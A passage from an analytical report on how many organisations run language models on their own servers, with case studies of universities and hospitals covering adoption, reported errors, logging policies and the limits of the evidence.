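| Companies considering their own hardware | Plans that come to nothing | Existing servers, and many rented ones |
| On-premise share of spending | Equipment for training and for other kinds of AI | Rented servers, and laptops people already own |
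| Downloads | Automated and repeated downloads | Copies passed on inside an organisation |
| Scans of cloud accounts | Forgotten files, and small models inside other software | Laptops and office servers |
| Scans of the internet | Decoys set up by researchers | Every server behind a firewall |

### Models that come with the phone or the browser

Far more people have a language model on their device than have installed one themselves. Apple and Google build small models into their newer phones, mostly to summarise messages and rewrite text, and Google also builds one into its Chrome browser.

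A website can also supply its own model. HTTP Archive's *Generative AI* describes how the page downloads a model file and runs it on the visitor's processor or graphics chip. The site can choose a model suited to its task, but the visitor has to wait for a large download. Alternatively, every site can use the one model built into the browser. Groups at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, are working on both approaches.

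Whether to count people who use a local model supplied by a device manufacturer or website depends on which kind of control matters. Their text can stay on the device, and the feature may keep working offline. But the manufacturer or website chooses the model and can replace it in an update, so users can't rely on being able to reproduce last year's answer, just as with a hosted service. A web page that runs a model locally can also still send the text to its owner's server. There are probably hundreds of millions of capable devices, but that figure doesn't measure how many of their owners use the feature.

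### What companies say they want, and what they do

People publicly give privacy and control as their main reasons for running their own models. In SiliconANGLE's *Open-weight AI models drive shift to data control* (2026), Together AI promotes open-weight models to businesses as a way to get savings, control and sovereignty over their data. Together AI sells hosting for such models, so its customers send their data to Together AI instead of OpenAI or Anthropic. That may be a sensible choice, but it gives them less control than a law firm gets from running a model on its own server.

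Companies that explain their own decisions talk more about money. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Fitz Nowlan, who leads AI at the software company SmartBear, said he was attracted to open-weight models by lower costs, faster responses and not having to worry that a lab would become a competitor. In August he was still testing whether the savings were real. Scott Likens of the consultancy PwC said open-weight models were among the top three subjects his clients raised, but added, "I don't see it at scale at this point".

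In November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor, and concluded that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption. They did not list privacy, though a study of hospitals or law firms might well have put it first. The committees want the US to build its own alternative, so they have a political interest in describing the use of Chinese models as widespread.

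Price explains traffic through gateways better than a wish for secrecy does. In VentureBeat's survey, the share of organisations that named the cost of a million tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure rose from 11 per cent in August to 23 per cent in September. Secrecy can't be much of a motive, because a company that sends its prompts to DeepSeek's model through Vercel lets at least two outside companies handle them.

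Customers who choose open-weight models for their low price can switch to closed models if those are cheap enough. On the Databricks coding test, the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM-5.3 each completed 93.1 per cent of tasks. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna, a closed model, matched Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.1 per cent and cost about 5 cents a task, compared with $1.62 for Opus. A company that wants cheap coding help no longer has to use an open-weight model or run its own servers.

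Many companies seem to want a weaker form of independence: having more than one supplier. In July, 64 per cent of the companies using the Databricks gateway had used only one developer's models, but by 2 November this had fallen to 28 per cent. These figures count every developer a company has tried since 20 July, even once, so the fall exaggerates how many companies now depend on more than one.

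Privacy seems to matter more where laws and professional rules are strict. Kulp describes open-weight models as far from the norm in business but more popular in highly regulated industries. Zhang and colleagues say that hospitals and government agencies prefer on-premise models for reasons of privacy and cost.

The cost argument assumes that a mid-sized hospital sends 648,000 requests a day, a remarkably high number that would be 324 per employee if it had 2,000 employees. On that assumption, a $150,000 server replaces a hosted bill of $900,000 a year. A hospital that sent a tenth as many requests would save much less, and the calculation leaves out staff costs, so privacy is a better reason than cost for running a model locally.

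### Companies that don't know what they run

VentureBeat also found that 27 per cent of responding organisations could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. The survey had only 102 respondents, so the true figure could easily be 20 or 35 per cent. Most respondents that ran open-weight models couldn't say whether any came from a Chinese laboratory.

A company that chose an open-weight model to control its version and its logs would know it had one. So for a good part of this 27 per cent, somebody else probably made the choice, perhaps a programmer looking for a cheaper model or a supplier who built one into a product. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other software without disclosing its origin. A customer that runs this software on its own server is self-hosting a language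 model without knowing it. If the supplier runs the software instead, the customer may be sending prompts to a company it has never heard of.

This also makes the surveys a less reliable measure of self-hosting, because managers who don't know which models they have are unlikely to know where each one runs.

### Why developers give up on open models

Open models are less common in finished products than in experiments. In the May survey, 51 per cent of developers who used open models ran them in production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. More developers used open models, so the gap was smaller as a share of everyone surveyed, with about 40 per cent running an open model in production and 45 per cent a closed one. Among users of each type, the gap was also smaller at the pilot stage, at 60 per cent for open models and 65 per cent for closed ones.

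Mozilla compared the problems named by 1,410 developers who either still used open models or had stopped using them. Cost and compliance troubled both groups about equally, but those who had stopped complained more about day-to-day operation. If the 1,410 are all the current and former users in the survey, about 230 of them, or one in six, had stopped.

Besides maintenance and infrastructure costs, 23 per cent of developers named deploying and scaling a model as a difficulty, and 22 per cent named a lack of specialised support. Only 12 per cent reported no major difficulty.

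The second most common complaint, raised by 26 per cent of developers and 39 per cent of those in South Asia, was about security, privacy or compliance. This is surprising, because privacy is the best-known argument for running a model yourself. The worry is reasonable, though, since anyone who self-hosts has to secure the server, while closed providers include security certifications in the service they sell. Other developers may have been thinking of a foreign host, or of a Chinese model they didn't trust.

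Among professional developers who use closed models, the share who reach production rises from 54 per cent in small businesses to 73 per cent in large enterprises. Among those who use open models, it rises only from 53 to 57 per cent. SlashData argues from these figures that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large companies would do better with open models too, so the problem must lie in the tools for running them.

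A large company often already has a contract with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic that its lawyers and security staff have approved. A developer there can put a closed model into production with little further discussion, while an open model may need a new review, a hardware budget and staff on call at night. Better tools would help with some of this, but they wouldn't speed up the legal review.

The survey also misses a common way of giving up self-hosting. A company that buys a server, tires of maintaining it and pays a host to run the same model still counts as a user of open models.

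### A plausible range

Among organisations with at least 100 employees that already use AI, probably around one in ten run a language model for staff or customers on servers they own or rent, but the evidence is compatible with anything from about 3 to 40 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on which organisations and uses are counted.

The low end of the range comes from VentureBeat's small sample of companies considering their own hardware. The high end is the share of developers in the May survey who had an open model in production, wherever it ran. That share is almost certainly too high for organisations in general, because many of those models run on hosting companies' servers and most organisations don't build AI applications. A figure near the bottom of the range is more likely, since one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June and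 the executives Kulp interviewed were mostly still experimenting. The share may well be higher in hospitals, banks and government agencies. There is no usable estimate for small firms like the solicitor's.

The number of organisations that run their own models is much larger if it includes those where even one employee uses Ollama on a laptop. By that standard, most very large companies already run local models, whether or not their managers know.

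Ollama's count of 8.9 million developers is the only large figure available for estimating how many individuals deliberately install a model. If a tenth of them regularly use a model on their own machine, that is about 900,000 people. If all of them do, and other programs add half that number, the total is about 13 million. The actual number is probably a few million, mostly programmers and enthusiasts, which is far fewer than the hundreds of millions who use ChatGPT.

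## What happened where institutions hosted their own models

Several universities and hospitals have published accounts of running language models for their own staff. One server was enough for a whole hospital because staff sent far fewer prompts than some planners had assumed. The accounts contain much less evidence on whether self-hosting made data safer.

### What Dutch universities needed and built

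On 16 March 2026, more than 80 people from Dutch universities, national computing organisations and similar European projects met in Delft to discuss hosting their own models. The report by Ahmed and colleagues summarises the talks and discussions. It is a good guide to the problems people face when running these models, but it is not a survey, so it can't show how common each problem is.

Privacy was one of the main reasons for self-hosting. University privacy officers had to negotiate and check the terms of each new commercial tool, which took up a lot of their time. Researchers also needed models that no provider could withdraw halfway through a project, and teachers needed reliable access. In one engineering course in Delft, 300 students used a model for weekly assignments over ten weeks.

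The universities' own services are small. Nebula, at VU Amsterdam, runs several open-weight models in Ollama on two graphics cards, and no more than about 35 people have used it at once. Delft's TULIP has three cards in one machine and mainly serves programs that staff and students write themselves. SURF, the IT organisation that Dutch universities share, is piloting a national service. Blablador, a larger German service, began on gaming cards with roughly one person running it. It now has a team of four and is hiring.

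As agents became more common, they caused trouble for the larger services. Blablador had to limit how many requests each user could make, and SURF had a similar experience. Some of Blablador's high-end Grace Hopper chips also failed frequently, while its gaming cards were surprisingly stable.

Other faults were harder for users to notice. In one case, the document reader in Open WebUI, a popular chat interface, extracted only a file's headers. Anyone who uploaded a report could have received a confident answer based on almost none of its text.

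Rules lagged behind the technology, and many researchers and students had no clear guidance on which data they could enter. In many places, "everybody is doing everything". Nebula also offers models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek through the same connection as its local ones. This is convenient, but a researcher who picks the wrong model could send a confidential interview to an outside company through the university's own platform.

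### Finding answers in internal documents

A downloaded model has not been trained on an institution's internal documents, so other software has to find the relevant passages and add them to the prompt. *MITRA* (Mallampalli and Dasu, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for CMS, an experiment with thousands of members at the particle physics laboratory CERN. The prototype runs a 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in Ollama, on server graphics cards with about 15 GB of memory.

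MITRA first compares the physicist's question with short summaries of all the experiment's analyses. After the physicist confirms the best match, it searches only the documents for that analysis. Without this step, it might answer a question about a dark matter search using a study of the Higgs boson.

When test questions used the documents' own wording, MITRA and an ordinary keyword search both ranked a relevant passage first every time. When the questions paraphrased the documents, MITRA did so for 75 per cent and keyword search for 13 per cent. Mallampalli and Dasu don't give the number of questions, but these scores are consistent with eight questions, with MITRA succeeding on six and keyword search on one.

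MITRA's developers measured only its search. They checked the answers that Mistral wrote from the passages informally, using questions that didn't fit the chosen analysis. When they asked how many Higgs bosons a dark matter search had discovered, for example, MITRA replied that the analysis was about dark matter instead of inventing a number. These tests show that a small local system can find the right page, but not that physicists can rely on what it writes. The developers report no user numbers or logging policy, and leave strict access controls for later. Another CERN experiment, ATLAS, is building a similar assistant on OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o mini, citing its balance of cost and quality.

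Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan processes patient data only inside a closed network, which rules out models hosted by outside providers. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, on one server with eight NVIDIA H200 cards. The hospital has used the system on its network since 14 September 2026.

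The model can search nearly 8,000 files of billing rules, medical guidelines and hospital manuals, and run small programs to count or sort what it finds. Enda and colleagues tested it on 180 questions about these files:

| What the model received | Correct answers, all questions | Correct answers, filtering and counting |
|---|---|---|
| The ten best passages from one search | 81.3% | 16.7% |
| Tools to search and calculate for itself | 97.2% | 87.8% |

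With no documents, the model got 10.7 per cent right, mostly by replying that the information wasn't available. One search is usually enough to look up a single rule, but not to list every billing category that meets some condition.

The developers both wrote the questions and built the document collection, so results may be worse for questions doctors write themselves. They drafted the questions with Anthropic's Claude models, which they could do because the test involved no patient data.

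### Accuracy against hosted models and manual work

Kimi K2.6 easily passed Japan's 2026 medical licensing examination, scoring 480 out of 500. On a public leaderboard with the same scoring, the best hosted models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 493, 2.6 percentage points higher.

However, the examination took place two months before Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, so some of the questions may have been in the model's training data. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor test of how well a model summarises a long, untidy patient record. The other two open-weight models the hospital considered scored 481 and 475, so the examination barely helped it choose. The hospital picked Kimi partly because it can read images, including scanned forms.

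The best evidence on real tasks comes from a 2,400-bed hospital in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) further trained Meta's small Llama 3 8B on medical texts and 592 of the hospital's own cases. Six emergency doctors then wrote discharge notes for 50 other past cases in a simulated record system, first by hand and later by editing the model's drafts.

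The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. Three other doctors rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been written. They gave the edited drafts an average of 4.38 for correctness and the handwritten notes 4.20. The edited drafts also scored higher for completeness and conciseness, by similarly small margins.

The order of the two sessions weakens the finding that the drafts saved time. Every doctor wrote all the notes by hand first, then saw the same patients again after an hour's break. They may have been faster the second time partly because they remembered the cases. A fairer test would have had half the doctors start with the drafts.

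The quality result is also weaker than it looks, because the raters saw the same 50 drafts several times. When Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first 50 evaluations, the edited notes were still rated more useful, but the gains in correctness, completeness and conciseness were no longer statistically significant. The drafts probably did not make the notes worse.

Six of the 50 drafts left something out, and one described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six doctors deleted the invented treatment, but the least experienced doctor left it in. A hospital that gives such a tool to junior doctors to save time needs to check their notes especially carefully.

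The Seoul study shows that a model small enough for a laptop can help with a narrow task after extra training. It compared the local model with writing by hand, so it doesn't show what a hospital loses by giving up a hosted model. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* adds evidence that extra training helps, using records from a Swiss hospital. A version of Mixtral 8×7B trained on the task wrote better German discharge notes than larger models without that training.

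### How much hospital staff used the models

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into its patient record program. It bought a $400,000 server with eight H200 cards, which it also uses for research and other AI work. When a doctor asks about a patient, the software adds up to 20 of the patient's hospital documents to the prompt.

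*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a month-long trial of the system with 28 doctors. Eighteen used it daily and five stopped using it. The hospital then opened it to all its doctors, nurses and students. From 8 May to 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, and 561 of them used it at least once a week.

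That is a good level of adoption, but it is only about 127 messages a day for the whole hospital. For their cost estimate, Zhang and colleagues assumed 648,000 requests a day at a mid-sized hospital, about 5,000 times as many. Their figure includes patients using automated services, and one message at Saint-Luc can cause several requests to the model, but neither seems likely to explain such a large difference.

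University Hospital Bonn saw similarly light use. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a week in which 22 radiologists used DeepSeek-R1 on a server with eight older A100 cards. They sent 40 requests in the busiest hour, and never more than two at the same time. The hospital has since made its self-hosted system an official service for more than 10,000 employees.

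For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested a much smaller model on a single A100 with simulated hospital traffic. It began to miss its response-time targets only above 10 requests a second, or 36,000 an hour. They also designed a simulated workload for a government service centre, where a model checks citizens' documents and translates conversations. A simulation can't show how often officials would use such a service.

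A third hospital, University Medicine Magdeburg, ran a 90-billion-parameter Llama model on a single H100 card. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 322 of the 1,484 employees the model was meant for had registered about two months after launch. Of the 91 who completed a survey, 57 used the model at least once a week, and 40 said it saved them at least half an hour a week.

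Nobody timed their work, and people who liked the system were probably more likely to answer. The hospital estimated that its tokens cost about ten times as much as a public cloud service's, but it considers the extra cost acceptable for keeping control of patient data.

### Errors that staff reported

The Bonn radiologists used ready-made prompts for ten tasks. None reported a critical error (one that could harm a patient if left uncorrected) when the model translated a report, corrected its grammar or simplified it for a patient. But three of the 16 who had it write a conclusion from the findings saw at least one, and two of those three saw several. One would expect this, since the text a model rewrites already contains the facts. The numbers are tiny, though, and only two radiologists tried the translation prompt.

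Doctors in the Brussels pilot could rate each answer but rated only 47 of 815, 22 of them negatively. The most common specific complaint was that the model had left something out. One doctor noticed that it never mentioned pathology results, because the software had not indexed them correctly. A better model would not have fixed this, just as it would not have helped the hospital where a length limit caused a penicillin allergy to be left out.

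Only one doctor reported an invented fact during the month. The model had written that the team was considering palliative care, which was not in the record but happened to be true. But about 94 per cent of the answers received no rating, and busy doctors may not have noticed or reported other mistakes.

In Magdeburg, 34 of the 91 people surveyed criticised the quality of the answers. Twelve of them mentioned false answers, such as invented references.

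### Who can read staff and student prompts

When an organisation moves from a hosted service to its own server, its employees' prompts go to the employer instead of the provider. Some employees may like this less, because their manager has more power over them than a stranger at OpenAI does.

The server's administrators can normally read anything stored on it. The institution's rules determine what they are allowed to read, and published accounts vary a lot in how much detail they give.

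| Service | What it records | Published limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nebula, Amsterdam | Token counts, models used and active users | Its gateway does not log conversation text |
| MITRA, CERN | Not described | None described |
| Hokkaido | Conversations, including the tools the model used | Users can't see one another's files |
| Bonn | Chats and technical data | Deletes chats after 30 days at most; no usage statistics for monitoring staff |
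| Saint-Luc, Brussels | Conversations, ratings and access to patient data | Access to patient data follows each user's existing permissions |
| Magdeburg | Each registered user's department | None described for chats |

Bonn's rules are the clearest. The hospital's works council, which represents employees, agreed to the system on condition that using it stayed voluntary and that the hospital did not collect statistics to monitor individual staff. The data protection officer set the 30-day limit on keeping chats. OpenAI and Anthropic normally have the same limit for prompts sent through their APIs, so running the model in the hospital's own data centre did not by itself shorten how long chats were kept.

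Nowak and colleagues warn that chat histories and server logs become internal data that need their own access rules, but the conditions they list don't cover which administrators may open a chat during those 30 days. A hospital that copies Bonn's arrangement should write those rules down and show them to staff before they first log in.

In Brussels, the project team reviews doctors' ratings and comments. The team also had the model sort conversations by title and first message, without examining the answers, to find out what people used the system for. This was a reasonable way to limit what the team saw, but a first message can still include a patient's name or reveal a doctor's uncertainty about a diagnosis. Griot and colleagues write that the application stores nothing permanently outside a session, but its screen shows each user's earlier conversations, so at least some text must remain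 after the session ends.

The system is also not entirely local, because it searches the hospital's own procedures through a Microsoft cloud service. Griot and colleagues report that no patient data goes to that service, but this depends on the software keeping patients' details out of the search queries.

Nebula's approach is the most attractive for universities because staff can see that the service is busy without reading what students ask. However, a chat window that lets students reopen old conversations still has to store them. Ahmed and colleagues note that detailed logs help staff find faults but also reveal more about individual users. Participants in Delft discussed letting people donate chats voluntarily, though a student may find it hard to refuse a request from a teacher who marks her work.

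### Effects on behaviour, breaches and quality

The studies vary greatly in how strong their evidence is about what a local model changes. The table ranks them roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Design | Studies | What they compared or measured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison | Song and colleagues | Notes by hand and with a local model | Same cases twice, always by hand first |
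| Before-and-after study at work | None of these | | |
| Technical test | Enda and colleagues; Mallampalli and Dasu | Exam scores and document searches | No ordinary users |
| Case report or survey | Griot and colleagues; Nowak and colleagues; Grünig and colleagues | Use, reported errors and opinions | No comparison group |
| Workshop report | Ahmed and colleagues | Experiences of people running services | No systematic measurement |

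None of these studies measured whether staff stop using unapproved hosted tools once they have a local one. One institution at the Delft workshop had counted about 3.5 million requests a month from its network to commercial AI services, but Ahmed and colleagues don't report a second count after it opened a local service. Magdeburg's survey did not ask about other AI tools, so its regular users may have given up ChatGPT or may use both. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* covers a children's hospital that launched an approved chatbot in 2023 and describes data on how hospital staff use such tools as sparse.

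No one has measured whether people reveal more to a local model, either. *Usability Evaluation of the Local Large Language Models* (Kivimäki, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Turku, suggests that people may feel freer to ask medical, religious or political questions on a device they control. That is plausible for someone alone with a laptop, but the opposite could happen at work. An employee might rather describe her burnout to ChatGPT on her own phone than to a model her employer runs.

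The thesis doesn't test either possibility. In the summer of 2024, six people put 40 questions to Llama 3 8B on a home computer. Kivimäki asked them to choose questions whose answers they could check. They judged 29 of 37 answers true or mainly true, excluding three rated neutral. One answer was that the former Finnish president Urho Kekkonen had been an accomplished ski jumper, when his sport was the high jump. The test included no hosted model for comparison, so it shows only that a small model from 2024 was often right and sometimes badly wrong.

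There is just as little evidence on breaches. Bonn's software blocks internet connections and shuts down parts of the system if a forbidden route opens. It detected no outside connection during the pilot, but one week with 22 users can't show that breaches become rarer. Researchers would have to follow many hospitals for years and count both break-ins to local servers and leaks from providers.

None of these hospitals compared the quality of staff's everyday work with a local model and with a hosted one. A hospital could test this fairly easily by having both models draft notes for the same invented patients, then asking doctors to rate the notes without knowing which model wrote them. Enda and colleagues plan a different test in Hokkaido. Once their system can read patient records directly, they will compare how long staff take to register cases before and after the change.
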